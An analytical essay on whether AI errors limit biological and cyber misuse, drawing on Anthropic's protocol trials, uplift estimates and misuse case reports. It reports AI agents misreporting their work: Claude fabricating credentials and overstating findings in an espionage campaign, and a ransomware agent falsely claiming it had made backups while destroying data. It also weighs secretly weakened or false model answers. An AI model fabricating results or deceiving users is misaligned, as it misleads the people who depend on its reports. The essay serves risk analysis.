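The problem is easier to measure in written plans than in laboratory work, because a grader can count the fatal errors in a plan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company released only to selected partners in April, reports the company's tests of the model, including a trial of this kind. In the trial, PhD-level biologists with no background in biological weapons or biodefence used a helpful-only version of the model. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for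 a difficult virology procedure that scientists had already published.

Graders marked each protocol against a 96-point scheme that included 18 checks for critical failures, any one of which would make the protocol fail. Anthropic said it would consider the result notable if people with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. The table shows the results with Mythos Preview and two earlier models.

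| | People or runs | Days allowed | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | | 4.0 |

No participant produced a complete protocol. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview and the best written with Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures, and all but two participants wrote protocols with at least four.

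The Mythos Preview group still wrote significantly better protocols than six biologists who had only the internet. The text of the card gives no average failure count for those six, but *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the card, lists average marks, taken from the card's chart, of 27% for the control group and 68% for the model working alone. In the trial of Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that people with the model earned an average mark of 67%, 1.97 times that of the control group, which implies about 34% for that group. These trials therefore found positive uplift in the quality of the plans, but a plan can earn two-thirds of the marks and still contain several errors that would each ruin it.

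The differences between models are less certain. The group with Opus 4.6 had more failures than the group with the older Opus 4.5, but also had a day less to work. An earlier group with Opus 4, which had only two days, averaged 8.4 failures. Chance could also explain some of the differences. If protocols written with the same model typically differ by about two failures, roughly what independent checks would produce, then two groups of ten have to differ by about 1.8 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The gap is 1.0 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and 2.3 between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

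The biologists also seem to have added little to what Mythos Preview could do alone. In five runs, the model worked as an agent, using tools without a person's help, and each run ended with three to five critical failures. On average, these runs did slightly better than the biologists who had the model's help, though five runs are too few to establish a difference. But the best biologist with the model had only two critical failures, fewer than any of the five runs. Perhaps a few people caught errors that the model missed, while most did not.

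### How much repair matters

If the 18 checks were independent and equally hard, an average of 4.3 failures would mean that a protocol had about a 76% chance of passing each check. Its chance of passing all 18, and so being complete, would be 0.76 to the 18th power, or about 0.7%. This is a rough illustration, not a result from the trial.

Now suppose that the user finds and repairs a share *q* of the errors before she uses the protocol. If *m* is the average number of failures, then:

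chance of a complete protocol = (1 − (1 − q)·m/18)¹⁸

| Average failures | No repair | Half repaired | Four in five repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 (Opus 4) | 0.001% | 0.8% | 17% |
| 6.6 (Opus 4.6) | 0.03% | 3% | 25% |
| 5.6 (Opus 4.5) | 0.1% | 5% | 31% |
| 4.3 (Mythos Preview) | 0.7% | 10% | 41% |
| 1.8 (Anthropic's threshold) | 15% | 40% | 70% |

Repairing four errors in five raises the chance of getting a complete protocol with Mythos Preview from 0.7% to 41%. In this calculation, a person with Opus 4 who repairs four errors in five is more likely to get a complete protocol (17%) than a person with Mythos Preview who repairs half (10%). Whether anyone notices the errors therefore matters more than which of these two AI models the person uses.

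Assuming that the checks are independent could make the estimated chance of a complete protocol too high or too low. If everyone failed the same four checks and almost nobody failed the other 14, the average would still be about four failures, but nobody would produce a complete protocol. If 24% of people failed every check and everyone else passed them all, the average would again be 4.3, but 76% of people would succeed. The trial results look slightly more like the first case. At most two of the 12 biologists with Mythos Preview had fewer than four failures, whereas independent checks would give about four such people on average. This is weak evidence because there were only 12 protocols.

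The repair rates are invented, and four in five is probably too high. The biologists already had 16 hours to look for mistakes, so the 4.3 failures are the ones they missed. If the same person checked again with the same model, they might find few of them. The formula also leaves out any new errors that repairs introduce.

A person can also find errors by trying the procedure, but how much this helps depends on what she learns from each failure. If she started with four errors and each failed attempt revealed one of them, she would succeed on her fifth attempt. If she learned only that something had gone wrong, she would have 18 places to look and would see no improvement until she had fixed all four errors. She might even undo a correct repair because the procedure still didn't work.

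Anthropic emphasises that even a protocol with a perfect score would be a long way from a working experiment, because the procedure is hard for experts too.

### What the expert testers found

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers, to test how much Mythos Preview would help someone who wanted to cause harm. They rated its help from 0 (no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). The median rating was 2, meaning the model gave specific information that would save an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. Most experts could work with the model towards a plan they thought had only narrow gaps, but closing those gaps still took substantial outside expertise.

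The weaknesses they reported all make errors more likely or harder to notice. The model stated speculative predictions as confidently as established steps, which removes a clue about which steps to check. Suppose a protocol has 18 steps, four of them wrong, and the user has time to check six. If the model flagged the six steps it was least sure of, and the wrong ones were among them, she could find all four. If every step sounds equally certain, six random checks will find one or two errors on average. In the formula for repair, *q* is 1 in the first case and 1/3 in the second.

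Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, lists invented citations among the limitations testers found, along with overconfidence and a tendency to agree with the user. An invented citation wastes the user's time if they look it up and gives them false reassurance if they don't.

The most common complaint about Mythos Preview was that it preferred complicated approaches to simpler practical ones. One evaluator said it suggested incorrect technical solutions that would guarantee failure. Extra steps alone also lower the chance of success when every step has to work. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a procedure with 18 steps succeeds 40% of the time and one with 30 steps 21%. A novice may still think the more elaborate plan looks more expert.

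The model also tended to build on a user's flawed assumptions instead of challenging them. If the basic idea can't work, adding detail won't fix the plan. Because this error begins with the user, a count of the model's false statements could miss it. A user who believes in her idea also has little reason to question a detailed plan that supports it.

Several evaluators independently concluded that the model helped users most in the areas they knew least about. One expert cautioned that this impression may partly reflect how hard it is to recognise errors outside one's own field. Suppose a plan contains ten errors. A specialist spots eight and thinks the plan is poor, while a newcomer spots one and thinks it is nearly finished. The newcomer would rate the same help higher, so user ratings are a poor measure of uplift for people without training. The same effect could distort experts' ratings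 of advice outside their specialty, which is hard to avoid when a plan covers many fields.

### Trials of new ideas

The protocol trial used a published procedure, so in principle a diligent person could find the right answers. Anthropic also ran trials in which participants had to devise something new. In the Opus 4.6 trial, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to design new biological workflows, either with a model or with only the internet. Those with a model scored about twice as high. But the expert graders did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed, and results with Opus 4.6 were not clearly different from those with Opus 4.5.

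The trial for Mythos Preview resembled the threat more closely. Ten PhD-level biologists without experience in weapons or biodefence had up to 16 hours with the model to develop a plan for a catastrophic biological scenario, and external experts graded the results. Anthropic would have considered even one plan notable if it was both credible and substantially better because of the model, but no plan met both conditions. Specialists reading the highest-rated plans still found technical gaps, and the graders saw the model elaborate ideas that could not work. Anthropic describes no control group, so the trial can't show how the same people would have done without the model.

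Specialists, by contrast, consistently constructed largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic concludes that the model multiplies abilities that people already have. The need to find and fix errors supports this, because fast drafts help people who can spot a bad step, while others may end up with a long plan and no way to tell which part is wrong. But the comparison is between different people, and the specialists may have had other advantages, such as knowing what had already failed.

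### Protocols by people without training

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives stronger evidence that AI helps non-experts write usable protocols. People who used leading models to write a virology protocol had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one compared with people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's errors cancel out its help for novices at this stage of the work.

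The odds ratio does not show how many people succeeded. An odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that 34% of the AI group wrote a feasible protocol if 10% of the internet group did, but only 4.5% if 1% of the internet group did. The first would be a large practical change, while in the second case almost everyone would still fail.

The institute also used a ten-point scale to score protocols that models wrote by themselves. A score below five means that at least one essential component is missing, so the protocol can't work. Models began to pass this mark in late 2024. Other language models did the grading, which could let errors through, but the institute checked some of the protocols in a laboratory and found them feasible. It published only that it had tested "select protocols", so the result shows that models can write a working protocol, but not how often they do.

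These findings don't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's. The institute's protocols covered several procedures, while Anthropic chose a particularly difficult one to test whether its models approached the abilities of highly specialised experts. A model could write feasible protocols for many ordinary procedures and still make four fatal errors in a harder one. The two organisations also marked protocols differently, and a scheme with 18 separate ways to fail is probably stricter than a single pass mark.

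AI could also help people find the errors. On written questions about failed experiments, the best models in the institute's tests scored almost 90% higher than human experts, who averaged 44% on the biology questions. By mid-2025, models had also beaten experts on questions that included photographs like those a novice might send. If this ability carried over to real work, it would raise *q*, and a moderate rise in *q* can matter more than a better first draft.

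As in other question-based tests, however, someone else had already noticed and described the problem. A model may also miss its own errors for the same reasons it made them. In one multi-stage design task, the models the institute tested could do individual parts but struggled to complete the whole. The institute reports that in its laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed, but people who were already making progress may have had more to ask about.

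### A tighter threshold and newer models

Before the trial of Opus 4.5, Anthropic said it would be an important sign of growing capability if a model-assisted group either scored more than twice as high as its control group or averaged fewer than 4.5 critical failures. The group using Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the first mark, scoring 1.97 times as high, and missed the second by more than one failure. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the limit from 4.5 failures to 1.8, saying that further analysis and discussions with experts had shown that the lower figure better represented the obstacles people meet in a laboratory. Two months later, the Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 failures, which would have met the old limit.

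The new limit is a more defensible sign that people can produce working plans. In the illustrative calculation, an average of 4.5 failures gives a 0.6% chance of a complete protocol, and 1.8 gives 15%. But the old limit was supposed to be an early warning, which is useful because it comes before most people succeed. Anthropic could have kept both. Changing a limit shortly before a model would have crossed it also makes the trials harder for outsiders to trust, even if the reasons are good.

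Anthropic acknowledges that its judgements increasingly rely on subjective assessments instead of results that are easy to interpret. In his newsletter post *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release that model under its existing safeguards, but argued that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and was not on track to reach the right answer reliably for Opus 5. His criticism covers the whole process, including the biology trials and tests of whether models can do AI research.

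Outsiders also have little to compare the trials with. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of an assessment of AI companies by a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, recorded a trial of this kind at Anthropic and none at six other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Anthropic trial had 8 to 10 people per group, who spent up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. With so few people and no similar trials elsewhere in that assessment, outsiders could not tell how much the results depended on Anthropic's choice of tasks and participants.

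When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it treated the model as able to help people with basic technical training produce known weapons. It judged that the model did not cross its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thinks that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These judgments concern the model's overall abilities, so they don't show how many fatal errors remain in the plans people write with it.

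Later models don't always make fewer errors on this kind of task. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz interprets the evidence as showing that Opus 5 is weaker than the Mythos models on biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. No counts of critical failures seem to be public for Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, so it is unclear whether people using these models would still average about four.

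A new count would be more informative if researchers also recorded the errors that participants caught. The published averages cover only the errors left in the finished protocols. An average of four could mean that the model made five errors and the biologists caught one, or that it made 20 and they caught 16. A novice who caught none would have five errors in the first case and 20 in the second.

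## Whether AI errors slow misuse

A model whose mistakes can ruin a biologist's protocol might also frustrate people who want to cause harm. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Malicious people without training need the most help from AI.
2. Because they lack training, they can't tell good advice from bad.
3. They follow the bad advice along with the good.
4. They fail, because one uncorrected error can ruin a dangerous procedure.

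Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a George Mason University professor who has recorded oral histories of cold-war bioweapons programmes, argues that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (The Economist, 2026) reports her argument and calls it the paradox of uplift. Joe Torres, a co-author of the Active Site trial, told The Economist that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

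AI errors can slow misuse without causing negative uplift. Suppose one in 100 malicious novices would succeed with only the internet, and 20 in 100 would succeed with a model that never made a mistake. If a real model's errors cut that to two in 100, they prevent 18 successes, although AI has still doubled the success rate. Even if errors made every novice fail, only one of the 20 successes they prevented would have happened without AI. When novices attempt something very hard, errors mostly reduce the benefit of AI, because few novices would have succeeded without it.

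### Errors compared with the alternative

People also make mistakes without AI. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points out that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and that a website can't help when something goes wrong. In Anthropic's planning trials, people with Claude 4 models wrote plans with substantially fewer critical failures than people who had only the internet. The models made errors, but they corrected or prevented more of the participants' mistakes. A similar experiment in 2023 found no clear difference, so the advantage seems to have grown as models improved.

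The last step of the argument is true of most novices but not all. Some errors are easy to notice, as when participants in the Active Site trial saw their cells die, and a few people with AI completed the core tasks. Luca Righetti, another co-author of the trial, told The Economist that any novice's success should not be dismissed. Trials compare averages, but the danger comes from the few people who do unusually well. However, the participants who succeeded had a fully equipped laboratory and worked with harmless materials. No public experiment has tested whether AI helps people make a real pathogen, or keep production going long enough to turn it into a weapon.

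### When one success is enough

An attacker who fails can often try again, and many attackers can try at once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The table shows what happens if AI errors halve the success rate from 5% to 2.5%.

| Attempts | 5% success each | 2.5% success each |
|---|---|---|
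| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 30 | 79% | 53% |
| 120 | 99.8% | 95% |

Halving the success rate halves the risk when attempts are rare, but it makes much less difference when they are numerous, and an attacker can make up for it by trying more often. If AI errors halve the success rate but the AI cuts the cost of each attempt to a quarter, someone with a fixed budget can make 120 attempts with a 2.5% success rate instead of 30 with a 5% success rate, and is more likely to succeed at least once.

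This makes the argument stronger in biology, where attempts are slow, expensive and very rare, than in computing, where one person can attack many targets in a day. But confident advice might persuade more people to try. In the film-trivia experiments, people with AI answered questions they would otherwise have declined. If something similar happened with dangerous projects, AI would increase the number of attempts while lowering the success rate, and the two effects could cancel out. Nobody seems to have measured this.

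### Assessments by RAND and GovAI

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject the idea that novices will fail because they lack tacit knowledge. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also talked to three models from 2024 and report that all three gave accurate guidance for producing live poliovirus. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons, and that safety tests that assume tacit knowledge is a barrier give false reassurance.

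The conversations are evidence about the accuracy of the advice, the *a* in the formula. They are weaker evidence about novices, because the two researchers knew enough to ask useful questions and recognise accurate answers. Members of the public in the British medical trial got poor results even with accurate chatbots. The bomb-maker is also a single case, chosen because he succeeded.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than many people thought. In 2024, Anthropic ran a trial of basic laboratory procedures with eight people and found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. If novices can learn the manual work, wrong information becomes a larger part of what stops them, and they would gain more from a model that made fewer mistakes.

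Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, draw a more sceptical conclusion from the history of weapons programmes. They argue that lacking the skill to handle living organisms is a greater barrier than obtaining materials, and that more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded if biological weapons were simple to develop. Their article predates the models used in the Active Site trial, but their point about handling organisms does not depend on how much a chatbot knows.

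Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates the risk instead of arguing that it is high or low. He considers individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. His model multiplies the number of people with each level of training by the share who could make such a virus, the share who would try in a given year, and so on. He estimates the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%). It would rise to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) if future AI met two conditions:

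- It enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza.
- It helps people write attack plans that experts judge satisfactory.

Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the report and gave median estimates of a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

These figures are conditional, and the Active Site trial suggests that mid-2025 models did not meet the first condition. A rough 95% interval for the difference between the trial's two groups on the core tasks runs from nine points worse with AI to six points better, which excludes a ten-point gain. The comparison is loose because the participants had different backgrounds and the tasks were safe substitutes.

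### Experts, novices and people in between

Righetti's estimates also show that it matters a lot who benefits from AI. The last two columns multiply his rounded figures to give the expected number of attempts per year by people able to make such a virus. They leave out the share whom the authorities would catch or stop.

| Group | People | Able to make the virus, now | Able, with the future AI | Attempts a year, now | Attempts a year, with the future AI |
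|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Bachelor's degree in science or engineering | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 0.006 | 0.132 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| Total | | | | 0.017 | 0.190 |

About half of the expected attempts now come from people with PhDs. With the future AI, about 70% would come from people with a bachelor's degree, because there are so many of them. If the AI's errors kept it from helping anyone without a PhD, the total would rise only to 0.026, about 1.5 times the current figure instead of eleven times. By these estimates, a model's errors could prevent most of the added risk if they stopped less qualified people. Part of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that less qualified people would be twice as likely to try if they had the AI.

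Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* nevertheless feared sophisticated actors more than novices. The article summarises safety tests of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and says that models generally speed up experts' research but confuse novices by flattering them, leaving out detail and showing poor strategic judgement. The errors that stop a novice only delay an expert, who can recognise and discard many of them.

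The counterargument is that people with the expertise rarely want to kill. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use a bioweapon. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. An AI that doubles the abilities of a tiny group may therefore add less risk than one that gives modest abilities to a large group, as in the table.

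People with some expertise may be the most worrying. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is one of many researchers particularly concerned about them, according to The Economist. They may know enough to notice a bad step but not enough to design the whole procedure, so they could gain the most from an error-prone model. The Economist also notes that the field lacks good data on whether AI helps people with biology experience more than novices.

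In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz quotes recent evidence from Anthropic. Teams of two used Claude Mythos 5 for 16 hours in a planning exercise with a beneficial aim. Two of the three teams of generalist biologists produced better and more feasible plans than all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that such work would take 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six teams are too few to show that specialist knowledge has stopped mattering, and the graders' estimates are a weaker comparison than teams working without AI would be. Still, general training seems to have been enough to use the model well, which weakens the argument that AI errors slow misuse by people with a biology degree.

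Studying experts also gives an earlier warning. If a model starts helping specialists before it helps beginners, a trial with beginners can show no effect while the risk from skilled people is already rising.

### Models that make fewer mistakes

Any protection that errors provide depends on models continuing to make them. Torres told The Economist that newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong genetic sequences, the kind of advice that worked out worst for participants in his team's trial. In the six months it took to publish the results, developers released four new leading models with better biological abilities. Active Site has scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026.

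Better models still make confident errors. Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with human researchers on AI research tasks and listed the model's typical failings. By Mowshowitz's reading, the most common was stating a guess as a fact without checking it. But success in a long procedure rises steeply as errors become rarer, so the protection that errors give against misuse might fade quickly after a long period in which trials find little change.

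### Fabricated results in a real espionage campaign

Trials can't show how attackers cope with errors when they have time, money and a strong reason to succeed. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-documented case. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into computer networks. The company calls the group GTG-1002 and believes it is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself.

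Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic describes as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The attackers still broke into a handful of the targets. In the two examples that Anthropic describes in detail, human operators spent between 2 and 20 minutes reviewing work that had taken Claude one to six hours. Those minutes cover decisions at key points, and checking may have taken longer in total. But much of the checking was probably quick, since trying a stolen password shows whether it works. The errors lowered the attackers' productivity without removing the advantage of having a model do most of the work.

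Anthropic doesn't say how many of the failed intrusions were due to fabricated results, and nobody knows how well the group would have done without AI. The case shows that skilled attackers can work around errors, but we can't tell from it how much the errors hindered them.

Less skilled attackers have also succeeded. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which a political activist, several people seeking money and a state espionage operator each kept up campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic says these campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing data belonging to roughly 200 customers of a software company.

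Anthropic chose these as its most notable cases, so they don't show how often attackers succeed. Someone who followed bad advice, got nowhere and gave up would be unlikely to appear. A broader sample supports the same conclusion, though. From 832 accounts it banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that high-risk users are now distinguished from low-risk ones by orchestration, the ability to organise AI systems and tools into a working operation, rather than by technical skill. Someone with that ability may not need to recognise a bad answer if they can have a program test it.

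### Ransomware that destroys the data

Criminals use ransomware to encrypt a victim's files and then demand payment for the key that restores them. If the software loses the key, the victim loses the files even if they pay.

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), a report from the security company Sysdig, describes what Sysdig calls the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from beginning to end. The AI agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records on a company's server, deleted the originals and left a ransom demand. It generated an encryption key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying.

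The payment address in the demand may have been another mistake, because it is a well-known example from Bitcoin documentation that a model could have reproduced from its training data. But the address is live and has received money, so Clark can't rule out that the attacker controls it. The agent also noted in its code that it had backed up the databases it was deleting, but Sysdig found no evidence that it had.

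*The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) reports a colleague's view that a person was still directing the agent and looked distinctly unskilled. If so, the case closely fits the first three steps of the argument, because an unskilled attacker relied on a model, did not notice its errors and probably earned nothing. The attack still destroyed the victim's data.

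Two other ransomware programs have similar flaws, with weaker evidence that AI caused them:

- **Sicarii** creates a new key each time it runs and then discards the part needed to recover the files. According to Computer Weekly's *Broken decryptor leaves Sicarii ransomware victims adrift*, the security company Halcyon has "moderate confidence" that the developers may have used AI tools, which could have contributed to the error.
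- **VECT** permanently damages every file larger than 128 kilobytes, which includes most documents and databases. Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) raises AI-written code as one of two possible explanations for an oddity elsewhere in the program, a list of countries to spare. The other explanation is that the developers reused old code. It does not attribute the destructive flaw to AI.

These cases show what happens when a flaw of this kind reaches victims, but they can't show that AI makes ransomware worse, because human programmers make such mistakes too.

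Suppose criminals attack 100 companies, each of which holds data worth $1 million and has no backup. If the ransomware works properly, 30 of them pay $200,000 and recover their data.

| | Criminals receive | Victims lose |
|---|---|---|
| Working recovery | $6 million | $76 million |
| Broken recovery, 30 still pay | $6 million | $106 million |
| Broken recovery, nobody pays | $0 | $100 million |

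The flaw doesn't reduce the criminals' income until victims learn that paying is useless. That income then disappears, but victims still lose more than they would have lost to competent criminals. Whether the error counts as negative uplift depends on whether the researcher measures the attackers' income or the damage. In the long run, lost income may lead some criminals to quit or to fix the program. The flaw doesn't hinder an attacker who only wants to destroy data.

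Failed or clumsy attacks can also kill. According to Transformer, the Aum Shinrikyo cult did not manage to release nerve gas as planned when it attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack, which did not involve AI, still killed 14 people and severely injured 50.

AI errors also burden defenders. After a ransomware attack, they have to work out whether a payment could restore anything and whether the attackers really copied the data they claim to have. Many defenders also use AI. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the GTG-1002 investigation, and an analyst whose model fabricates results has to check them, just as the attackers did. A model that often makes errors therefore slows both sides, and it may slow defenders more if they have to be right about every system while an attacker needs only one way in.

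### Why feedback makes errors cheaper in computing

The JADEPUFFER agent corrected one of its errors but not another. When it created an account and could not log in, it found the likely cause and issued a working correction 31 seconds after the failed attempt. It also encrypted a victim's data without saving the key, and it never corrected that error. The failed login was immediately apparent, but the encryption looked successful, so an attacker would discover the problem only when a victim paid and asked for the data back.

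VECT's history fits the same explanation. Check Point Research found the flaw in every known version, including one that predates the current release. The program runs to the end and leaves files that look encrypted, so its operators have no sign that recovery is impossible until somebody tries it.

Fast feedback is common in computing because a program can test most steps immediately and often report which one failed. Attackers can also automate the testing. One espionage group described by Anthropic used agents to check whether security products detected its software and to revise the software if they did.

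Biology rarely works this way. Lentzos and colleagues stress that living organisms evolve, respond to small differences in handling and behave unpredictably at every stage of weapons development. People therefore learn through long trial and error. Even if each failed attempt reveals one error, five attempts take fifty days when each lasts ten days, compared with five minutes when each lasts a minute, and the person has to replace the materials each time.

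A slow procedure also gives other people more time to notice. Each new order of materials gives a supplier another chance to ask questions, and repeated failures increase the risk of an accident. In computing, failed attempts can also alert defenders, but an attacker can move to another target within minutes.

Batalis told Transformer that analysts can learn from a huge number of successful and failed cyberattacks, but from fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks. Researchers can already see that AI errors have not stopped cyberattacks, but in biology they have to infer the effect of errors from trials and tabletop exercises.

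### Where errors plausibly hold people back

The evidence supports different conclusions for different users and tasks:

| Users and task | Do errors hold them back? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people doing long laboratory procedures | Plausibly, with mid-2025 models | Feedback is slow and they can't easily find the faulty step |
| Untrained people writing plans | Partly | Their plans contain fatal errors, but fewer than with the internet alone |
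| People with general biology training | Less, and probably less over time | They can filter some errors and improve weak drafts |
| Specialists | Mainly by costing time | They recognise many bad suggestions |
| People breaking into computer systems | A little | They can test most results quickly |
| People running ransomware | Their income may suffer | The victim loses the data anyway |

Only the first row comes close to the original argument, and the Active Site trial in that row can't separate the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the work. A trial could test the argument directly by giving one group a model's ordinary advice and another group the same advice with experts' corrections. If the second group did much better, errors would be holding the first group back. No laboratory trial seems to have done this with novices.

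The laboratory evidence is also limited to models from mid-2025. People who can use only older or weaker models would encounter more errors, and for longer, so AI errors may protect longest against people with the least access to good AI. That protection matters little if a model good enough to help them becomes freely available a year or two later.

### Weakening answers on purpose

Accidental errors become rarer as models improve, but a developer could make a model less useful to suspected attackers on purpose. The developer could refuse to answer, switch to a weaker model and tell the user, weaken the answer without telling the user, or give a deliberately false answer. These options differ in how much they protect people and how honest the developer is with the user.

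Anthropic planned two kinds of safeguard for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. For requests about biology or cyberattacks, the safeguards visibly passed the user to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. For a narrow set of requests about building leading AI models, the company planned to make Fable 5 less effective without telling the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. After a strong public reaction, it agreed within 48 hours to make these safeguards visible too. The hidden version was meant to stop rivals from copying Anthropic's progress as well as to reduce risk, so it is an imperfect test of how people would react to a measure against weapons.

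Anthropic hid the safeguard because a visible one shows people where the limits are. To remain effective, a visible safeguard has to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. Mowshowitz estimates that Fable 5's safeguards as a whole are triggered by about 5% of ordinary requests, but he still thinks a visible switch is better. He argues that if 3% of requests come from people who worry that Anthropic has secretly weakened their answers, that does more damage than openly downgrading ten times as many requests as the hidden safeguard would have affected. Anthropic called its decision to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff".

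The formula for following advice shows another drawback of secretly giving users a weaker model. Suppose the hypothetical intermediate user, who gets 70% right alone, normally uses a model that is right 90% of the time. She can be more careful if she learns that she is getting a weaker one, but otherwise she trusts it as much as before. The acceptance rates below are invented.

| Advice | AI accuracy | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Change in her accuracy |
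|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 90% | 90% | 80% | +18.7 points |
| Refusal | | | | 0 |
| Weaker model, user told | 60% | 70% | 30% | +4.2 points |
| Weaker model, user not told | 60% | 90% | 80% | −6.2 points |
| Always false, user not told | 0% | 90% | 80% | −56 points |

In this example, the same weaker model helps a user who knows about the switch and harms one who doesn't. Secretly weakening a model can therefore cause negative uplift for legitimate users whom a safeguard flags by mistake. A refusal would leave them no worse off than they were without AI.

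Knowingly false answers would do the most damage, and much of it would fall on the wrong people. The hypothetical novice gets 20% right alone and accepts 90% of wrong advice, so false answers lower her score by 18 points, compared with 56 for the intermediate user. A refusal already denies the novice any gain from the AI. Lying to her would further reduce only what she could have done without help, which is very little for a dangerous procedure. An expert attacker has more to lose but is more likely to spot the lie.

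Deliberate errors could affect many innocent people. Suppose ten in a million users of a biology assistant have bad intentions, and a filter catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 10,000 legitimate users, more than 1,000 for every malicious one it caught. Refusals would annoy those users and make them look elsewhere, but deliberately wrong answers could lead some of them to ruin experiments or make bad decisions about treating patients. The errors would be especially hard to find in biology, where slow feedback would hide them from legitimate users as well as attackers.

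Deception could still have advantages over refusal. An attacker who is refused knows to look for another source, while one who gets a false answer might keep pursuing a plan that can't work. A false answer would also reveal less about what the safeguard detects. These benefits last only as long as the attacker believes the model. Once people learned that a developer's model lied about certain subjects, attackers would check its answers against other sources, and legitimate users would have to do the same. Some errors could also make a dangerous experiment more dangerous for the person doing it and those nearby, just as destructive flaws in ransomware made attacks worse for victims.

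Deliberate lies would also make a model harder to evaluate. Researchers who got false answers about a dangerous procedure could not tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or was hiding it, so they could underestimate how much it would help someone who got past the deception. Refusals are easier to interpret, because developers can test a helpful-only version of the model that doesn't refuse.

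Visibly switching to a weaker model is a compromise for requests that are usually harmless, as long as the weaker model's answers would not help an attacker much. Refusing is safer when even partial help could be dangerous. Both approaches give legitimate users less help, but neither leads them to trust an answer that the developer has deliberately made worse.
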